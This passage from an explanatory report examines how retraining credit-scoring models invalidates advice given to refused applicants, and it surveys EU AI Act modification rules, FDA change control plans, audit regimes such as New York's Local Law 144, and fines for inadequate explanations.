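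| A supplier's silent update | The credit agency counts missed payments differently, or an AI company replaces the language model behind the lender's agent | The description of the inputs; for the agent, tests of its citations and of the effect of surnames |
| New prompts or tools | Staff tell the agent to ignore one-off payments, or let it read tax records | The description of how the system works, and the notice that tells applicants which data it uses |
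| A changed population with the same model | Wages and prices rise by 10% | Error rates, and what a given score means |

The last kind is the easiest to miss. If wages and prices both rise by 10%, someone who earned 35,000 euros now earns 38,500 and gains 7 points under version 4.2, although she can't afford a larger loan than before. The arithmetic in her letter is right, but a score of 620 no longer corresponds to the risk stated in the documentation.

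Advice can also fail while the model stays the same. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose circumstances changed while they followed the advice. For example, an applicant might pay off part of her debt as advised, but rising interest rates could cancel the improvement. The advice failed more often when the trend was stronger, even when it came from methods designed to be robust. Their own method did better, but it needs a forecast of how applicants' circumstances will change.

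Competition between applicants has a similar effect. Suppose the lender has a fixed budget and approves the 500 best applications each month instead of everyone above 620. If it tells all refused applicants to reach last month's lowest successful score, many of them will come back with that score and some must be refused again. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) instead train software to choose a target score that should remain sufficient for a stated period. The software beat existing methods in simulations, but fewer people reach a higher target.

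### How often earlier advice fails

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to study how retraining a model affects its advice. They generated advice from models trained on the German Credit data, then retrained the models on a later version with corrected errors. With logistic regression, 4% to 8% of the original advice failed after retraining. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 35% to 37% failed. With a third type of model, either all or none of it failed, depending on how the researchers generated the advice.

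They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice which asks for less is more likely to fail. Methods that look for the smallest sufficient change leave people just above the pass mark, where a small shift is enough to refuse them. For a simple linear model whose pass mark moves up by δ, the share of advice that fails is:

1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average margin by which the advice clears the old pass mark. If the pass mark rises by 5 points, 39% of the advice fails when the average margin is 10 points, and 22% fails when it is 20. The advice in our applicant's notice had no margin, so any rise in the pass mark would make it fail.

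The results were worse on real loans from different periods. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) used 2,102 small-business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012. When they retrained a logistic regression on shifted data, advice from two ordinary methods still worked in only 16% and 31% of cases. Their own method looks for advice that would survive the worst change in the model's weights within a set limit, and 98% of its advice still worked. That advice required about twice as much change as advice from the less demanding ordinary method, but slightly less than advice from the other.

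*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) is the broadest comparison, and tested each method's advice against 200 changed versions of each model. These are some of its results for HELOC, a dataset about credit secured on people's homes. Distance is the average change per input, relative to how much that input usually varies.

| Method | Advice still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|
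| Standard method (Wachter) | 52% | 0.435 |
| APΔS, built for small changes in a model's parameters | 95% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE, which checks advice against 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strictest setting | 100% | 1.367 |

On a medical dataset, only 58.5% of the advice from APΔS still held after the model changed, and only 11% did when the researchers retrained the model from a different random starting point. Lenders therefore have to test even a promising method like APΔS against the kind of update they actually make. The comparison covers only neural networks and doesn't account for whether people can change the inputs or how long that would take.

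In one study, changing the random starting point when retraining a neural network altered 4.6% of predictions on average, about twice as many as adding new data did (2.2%). A lender that keeps the starting point fixed can therefore avoid needlessly invalidating some of its advice.

### Who pays for keeping advice valid

The lender can honour earlier advice by scoring returning applicants with both the current version and the one named in their letter, and approving them if they pass either. Our applicant would get her loan with 620 points under version 4.2. The lender bears the cost of making some loans that its newer model rates as too risky. Suppose 100 people a year come back after following the advice in their letters, and the new model would refuse 48 of them, as in the HELOC results for the standard method. If the risk of default for those 48 is 4 percentage points higher than the lender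 normally accepts, and each default costs 5,000 euros, honouring the advice costs about 9,600 euros a year.

The promise must be conditional, because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive lets a lender grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The lender should therefore promise to apply the old scoring rule until a stated date, and say that new facts, such as a large new debt, can still lead to a refusal.

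Putting an expiry date on the advice without committing to honour the advice until then takes almost no effort, but the applicant bears the risk of every retraining before that date. A short period may also be useless. If a missed payment counts against her for 12 months, advice that is valid for three months can't help her if she has to wait for the missed payment to stop counting. The period should be at least as long as the slowest step in the advice. In this example, a lender that retrains every quarter would need to keep about four old versions in use.

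Robust advice burdens the applicant in another way. To protect her in case the income weight was halved, the lender would have had to advise an income of 55,000 euros, which meant a raise of 20,000 euros instead of 7,500. If the weight had then stayed at 2, she would have earned 12,500 euros more than she needed for the loan, or more likely given up. A modest margin is reasonable, but for large changes it is fairer for the lender to honour its advice, because the lender decides when to retrain.

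When retraining the model, the lender can also check, before releasing a version, how many people with unexpired letters would be rejected despite following them. It can then choose a slightly less accurate version if that version would reject far fewer of them.

### Planned changes and substantial modification in the AI Act

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a credit model, the provider normally does this itself. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a lender becomes the provider by making such a modification, the lender must repeat the assessment.

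According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) confirms that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

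Suppose the vendor of the credit model planned to retrain it every three months without changing any weight by more than 25%. Halving the income weight is outside that plan, but it is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance, for example by making the model less accurate for young borrowers than the requirements allow. Using the model for mortgages would more clearly be a substantial modification, since the vendor assessed it only for personal loans.

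CERRE works through similar cases for a tool that ranks job applicants. If an employer also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, adds performance reviews to its data and has it analyse videos, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the same is true when the employer retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings, or receives an update with a different language model. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on such questions.

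A vendor can avoid repeat assessments by writing a very broad plan, but a plan that allows any change "that maintains performance" gives an authority nothing to check. Small changes can also add up. If the plan lets each retraining cut a weight by 10%, seven retrainings can more than halve it. CERRE suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, although it wants routine updates to remain outside the rule. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule, but the argument for periodic checks is still sound.

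Judging each system separately can also miss problems that a change to one system causes in another. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital's software for estimating surgical risk gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those estimates to decide when to alert nurses, and it may now work worse even though it hasn't been changed. Our lender faces the same risk if it uses a credit agency's score as an input.

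A significant change in design ends the exemption for older systems, so a lender that relies on it has to check for such changes as well as for "substantial modification". Because the two tests are worded differently, the lender should record how it judged each change under both.

Neither test protects the refused applicant. Retraining can comply fully with the Act and still make the advice in thousands of letters wrong.

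### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

Makers of medical devices in the US can have changes approved in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer doesn't need a new approval for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan already authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the three parts of such a plan. The right-hand column applies them to credit.

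| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | Possible equivalent for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it plans | Retraining every quarter with the same three inputs; no weight more than 25% from its originally assessed value |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, validate and release the changes | Which loans to use, which tests to repeat, the pass thresholds, and how to update letters and return to the old version |
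| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Error rates by age before and after; the number of unexpired letters that would become wrong |

The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that the impact assessment compares the modified device with the unmodified one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the manufacturer should assess changes individually and together, and link each change to its methods in a table. Similarly, in credit scoring, a small cut in the income weight and a small rise in the pass mark might each be harmless, but together they could exclude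 many low-risk applicants.

The plan can cover both automatic changes by software and manual changes by staff. FDA can also require suitable labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature 2.0 is an authorised example. It analyses Apple Watch pulse data for signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Apple's plan listed software modifications that defined "the region of potential changes" to its algorithms. A protocol described how Apple would verify and validate these modifications. Apple can therefore improve the algorithms within that region without applying again each time. The article also quotes a complaint that little public information exists about which devices have such plans and what the plans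 contain.

The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, which is the main difference from the EU's treatment of credit models. A credit model's vendor assesses its own plan, so a lender should ask to see the plan before buying and have someone independent check whether its limits are specific enough for a test to show that a change has breached them.

### A procedure for each update

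1. Give a version number to everything that can affect a decision or its explanation, including the pass mark, the baseline, the letter templates, any prompts and tools, and suppliers' components. Keep old versions in working order while letters based on them are valid or people can still complain.
2. Log each change, with the reason for it, the person who approved it, and the part of the change plan that covers it.
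3. Run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of cases and compare the scores, decisions, reasons and advice.
4. Repeat the automated tests of explanations, and the user tests if the letters or the screen have changed.
5. Release the new documents, notices and baseline at the same time as the new model.
6. Keep the previous version ready, and decide in advance which results will make the lender return to it.

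Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments are a good model for the third step because they hold the people and the advice fixed and compare what the models do with them. Comparing the models' internal weights wouldn't work if the new version had a different structure. The lender's fixed set could contain several thousand past applications, some difficult cases chosen by staff, and the conditions promised in every unexpired letter. Four of its cases might look like this:

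| Applicant | Old score | New score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 euros, one missed payment, two years at address | 545, refused | 540, refused | The income she would need without the missed payment rises from 42,500 to 55,000 euros |
| 42,500 euros, none, two years | 620, approved | 607.5, refused | The decision, and a promise in a letter |
| 26,000 euros, one missed payment, two years | 527, refused | 531, refused | The second reason changes from income to time at address |
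| 25,000 euros, none, eight years | 615, refused | 620, approved | The decision |

The third row ranks the reasons by how many points the applicant would gain with the baseline applicant's value for each input. Under the old version, the baseline income of 40,000 euros would add 28 points. Three years at the address would add 25, with 5 for the extra year and 20 because the joint deduction would no longer apply. Under the new version, the baseline income has to be 50,000 euros for the baseline applicant to still pass. That income would add 24 points, while three years at the address would still add 25. A lender that compared only decisions would miss the changes in the first and third rows.

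The lender should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed, so that it notices small changes that add up. If it investigated every update that altered more than 1% of decisions, it would investigate most retrainings of a neural network, since even adding data altered 2.2% in the experiments. A limit of 3% might be more practical for ordinary decisions. For people who followed unexpired advice, the limit should be zero unless the lender honours the old version.

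Some changes happen between updates, so the lender also needs triggers for retesting. These are suggestions:

- a supplier announces a change, or a nightly run of 50 fixed applications through the whole scoring system gives a different result
- applicants' average income moves by more than 5% from its level in the test data
- borrowers in any age group miss clearly more payments than the documentation predicts
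- someone changes a prompt, a tool or the pass mark
- the lender refuses a returning applicant who met the terms of an unexpired letter.

To detect the last trigger, the lender has to search its log for returning applicants. It can use the results to calculate two measures that Ceccon and colleagues use in their simulations: how many people manage to follow the advice, and how many of those people the lender then approves.

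After returning to an old version of the model, the lender still has to rescore the people it refused while the newer version was running and correct their letters. If the credit agency has changed its formula, the old model will receive inputs it wasn't trained on, and its test results will no longer apply.

### Systems that change too often to test first

A credit model has little reason to change every day, because it takes months or years to find out whether a borrower repays. A fraud model has more reason to change often, because criminals adapt quickly. If a model that blocks suspicious payments learns from new cases every hour, thorough automated tests might not finish before it changes again, and a user study takes weeks.

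The simplest solution is to let a copy of the model learn continuously but update the live version only once a week, after testing. The live model can then be up to a week behind changes in criminals' methods. If that delay is too long, the operator can set limits that software enforces on every update. For example, the software could test each update on a few hundred fixed cases within minutes and keep the last accepted version if too many decisions or main reasons change. A plan written in advance can allow this kind of learning under both the AI Act and the FDA's rules, but only within the limits it sets.

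More thorough tests then have to come after release. If the operator checks 300 randomly chosen explanations a day and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate that day was below about 1%. The operator also has to save each version that made a decision, or enough of the updates to rebuild it. It doesn't need to repeat user studies every hour as long as the explanations use the same templates and list of possible reasons.

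If the model may change, the operator can still explain today's decision. But it shouldn't tell someone what would lead to approval in the future, because the changed model may decide differently, unless it promises to honour that advice.

If an agent is built on a rented language model, the lender should pay for access to a fixed version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. The lender should also regularly run a set of old files through the agent, each one several times. If the supplier offers neither a fixed version nor notice, the lender can't establish which system produced a recommendation and shouldn't let the agent decide anything. The agent can still extract figures for the scoring formula if a loan officer checks them.

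## Showing who is responsible and proving compliance

Besides disclosure, accountability requires a named owner for each duty, a way for the applicant to contest the decision, a reviewer with the power to correct it, and consequences for a firm that fails in its duties. Our applicant's refusal notice fully explains the decision and names someone who can review it. But if that person has no authority to change the decision, he can only read the notice back to her when she calls.

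### Three firms and one refusal

Suppose a supplier trained a credit model and licenses it to a scoring company, which runs it on credit records and sells the scores under its own name. A lender sends in an applicant's income and address, gets a score back, and refuses anyone who scores below 620. Under the AI Act, the scoring company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The supplier must agree in writing with the scoring company on the information and technical access it will give, but the Act does not require the supplier to explain anything to the applicant.

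An applicant asks why a lender refused her. The lender knows that she scored 545 and needed 620. The scoring company knows how many points she lost for a missed payment, but not the lender's pass mark. Only the supplier knows why the model has a joint deduction. All three could answer truthfully and she still wouldn't learn that she would have failed even without the missed payment, because working that out requires both the scoring company's formula and the lender's pass mark.

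One firm therefore has to answer to her for the whole explanation. It should be the lender, which made the decision and is probably the only one of the three she has heard of. Its contract should make the scoring company return the factors and recalculated scores with every score, and answer follow-up questions within, say, five working days. The scoring company needs similar terms from the supplier. The firms could then divide responsibility like this:

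| What is wrong | Owner | What the owner can change | If the owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missed payment is someone else's | Scoring company's data manager | The record, and scores already sent to lenders | Complaint to the data protection authority; claim for compensation |
| The letter gives the wrong reasons | Lender's head of credit | The letter, and others with the same fault | GDPR fine |
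| The joint deduction is a programming error | Supplier's lead developer | The model | Contract penalty; the scoring company must still correct or withdraw the system |
| The decision is unreasonable in her case | Lender's reviewer | The decision | Complaint to the authority, or a court case |

The owner should be a person with a deputy, since a complaint addressed to "the risk department" can easily end up with nobody handling it. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The framework applies within one firm, so contracts have to assign responsibilities between firms.

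### Handling a challenge

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of a European standard on quality management, defines a complaint as a claim that a system doesn't conform to the rules or "has caused or is causing harm". By that definition, the applicant needn't cite a law or know which firm made the mistake. The lender could handle her complaint in five steps:

1. Record the complaint, however it arrives, and collect what the other two firms hold. She deals only with the lender.
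2. Rerun the logged case and check each input against its source.
3. Give the file to a reviewer who took no part in the original decision and can approve the loan.
4. Reply in writing within ten working days, saying what the reviewer checked, what has changed and where she can complain next.
5. If the same fault could affect other people, find them in the log, rescore them and write to them.

Firms are most likely to skip the last step. The draft standard defines a corrective action as one that eliminates the cause of a problem and prevents it from recurring. If the scoring company confused our applicant with someone who has the same name and date of birth, deleting the missed payment corrects only her score. The corrective action is to change the matching rule, and the lender still has to find the others who were harmed.

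The lender should also count how often a review changes the outcome. If reviewers upheld all 200 refusals that people contested last year, either the model is very accurate or the reviewers don't think they are allowed to overrule it. The lender can find out which by adding ten invented files with obvious errors to the reviewers' caseload.

### Who checks the firm

A firm can assess itself, an outside auditor can examine it, or a regulator can inspect it.

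| | Self-assessment | Third-party audit | Regulator's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything in the firm, but a supplier's model only by contract | Whatever the contract allows | Documents and data by law; source code under stricter conditions |
| Independence | None | Limited, because the firm usually chooses and pays the auditor | High, but subject to budgets and political priorities |
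| Cost | Staff time | A fee and staff time, for every audit | Public money, and the firm's time |
| Evidence it can check best | Every version and the full log, continuously | A sample of reruns, the explanation tests, staff interviews | Complaints and records from several firms; documents a firm would rather keep private |
| Main weakness | People assess their own work | The contract can exclude the awkward questions | It may never happen |

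The lender, as a customer, can also carry out its own audit of the scoring company. This audit is less independent than a third party's, but the lender has a strong interest in finding faults because it has to defend the loan refusals.

Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes for showing conformity with the AI Act, internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII). Article 43 determines which applies:

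- For credit scoring, hiring, education and most other uses listed in Annex III, the provider uses internal control. No outsider has to approve the system before release.
- For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications covering the high-risk requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, which often involves a notified body.

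The first outsider to examine a credit model's technical file may be an authority responding to a complaint years after the model's release. For a bank, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. A lender that wants an independent opinion sooner has to require one in its purchase contract.

### The quality management standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted the draft standard prEN 18286 as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows the standard can now claim a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers, which are mainly those of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything", which overstates its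 effect.

The October 2025 draft has clauses on roles and authorities, competence, documentation, suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after release, serious incidents and nonconformities. "Quality" in the draft means compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. An assessor can use these clauses to check whether the scoring company has a procedure for correcting faults and whether staff follow it. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, explains that when a notified body does the checking, it examines the system's documentation, carries out surveillance and assesses proposed changes.

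The standard is written for providers, so it doesn't cover a lender that only buys scores. Following it also doesn't replace rerunning cases, because a firm with excellent procedures can still send a letter with the wrong reasons. A bank that builds its own model has less use for the standard, because the Act treats compliance with financial rules on internal governance as meeting most of Article 17.

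### What happened to New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make firms prove something about their algorithms. It requires an independent auditor to test an employer's automated hiring tool for race and sex bias every year. *Null Compliance* found that few of the employers it studied had posted an audit, but many of the others may have been exempt. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. An employer that says it weighs the score equally with an interview is therefore outside the law.

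*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits, published in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

Each audit reports impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The law sets no minimum ratio, so these results don't violate it, and an employer could comply even with a published ratio of 0.3.

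The ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the example had 25 more applicants, all women who didn't state their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 125 = 0.32 and their ratio 0.64. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 65 ÷ 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the known ones.

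Some audits couldn't have detected bias. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants, and some had produced the scores with a random number generator. Employers may also pool their data, so a firm can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", and none of its published audits recorded a failure. Much of this was within the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law largely lets auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would limit that freedom with criteria modelled on financial auditing, which cover governance and risk assessment as well as the ratios.

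Enforcement was weaker still. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

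The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### Fines for inadequate explanations

European data protection authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In May 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank 300,000 euros. The bank's software had rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit score, and when he asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms. In a similar case in September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for giving inadequate answers to several customers with good credit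 who had asked why they were rejected. Both firms cooperated, which reduced their fines.

Courts can also penalize companies for delay. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in accumulated penalties because it hadn't complied with an order to explain automated decisions about drivers' accounts.

These sums are far below the GDPR's maximum of 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but large compared with the cost of writing a proper letter. Under the AI Act, fines for breaching provider and deployer duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, but the high-risk duties don't yet apply. Article 86 isn't among the duties listed under this maximum, so the penalty for refusing someone an explanation will depend on national law.

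### Whether disclosure gets in the way of accountability

Critics of transparency rules argue that disclosure can replace accountability, because a firm can publish a document and the legislature can say that it has acted without anyone having to change a decision. New York is good evidence for this. An employer there could publish a poor ratio without consequence, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the published audits. Disclosure may even do harm if a meaningless "pass" reassures people who would otherwise have complained.

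People need information about an AI system to inspect it or contest its decisions. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because an auditor had described them in a public document. The Comptroller needed the published audits to show that the city had missed problems. The Berlin customer had reason to object because he knew his own income and credit score.

Both sides are right about the cases they cite, but the cases differ in what followed the disclosure. The Berlin customer could demand reasons for his own rejection and complain to an authority that could investigate and fine the bank. Under Local Law 144, a rejected job candidate in New York gets only group averages, with no reasons for the rejection, and a complaint might not have reached anyone. So a disclosure rule is worth having if somebody has the right, the means and a reason to act on the information. But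 a fine doesn't get the customer his credit card, so a reviewer who can change the decision matters as much as the regulator.

### A checklist for the assessor

The assessor may be an employee, an outside auditor or an official, but should always choose the cases, because a lender picking its own 50 refusals would pick ones that make it look good. The report should list everything the assessor asked for and didn't get. The thresholds for letters and explanations come from the combined requirements and the test plan, and the other figures are suggestions.

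| Ask for | Rerun or check | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all systems that affect decisions, including those the firm considers exempt | Compare it with invoices and with what staff say they use | Any missing system |
| The owner of each duty, and the contracts with suppliers | Call the contact in the refusal letter; request the factors behind one score from the scoring company | The contact can't change a decision, or the factors don't arrive on time |
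| The log and every archived model version | Rerun 50 refusals | Any score or decision that differs without an explanation |
| The letters for the same 50 refusals | Compare the reasons with the logged factors | Any reason the model didn't use, or a minor one placed first |
| The explanation tests, with data, code and the date someone set the thresholds | Repeat the fidelity and deletion tests on new cases | A missed threshold, or one set after the results |
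| Error or approval rates by group, with the number of people whose group is unknown | Recalculate the best and worst cases | Invented data, an undisclosed number of unknowns, or a conclusion that the worst case would reverse |
| All complaints from the past year | Review 20 closed cases independently | An obvious error that the reviewer left in place |
| One confirmed fault and its correction | Search the log for others it affected | The firm corrected only the person who complained |
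| The list of changes since the last assessment | Compare checksums of the live system with the approved version | Any change without an owner and a test result |

One false reason in a letter is enough to fail that line, even if the other 49 letters are right. The assessor should then draw a larger sample to find out whether the mistake was isolated, and the lender should write to the applicant without waiting for the result.
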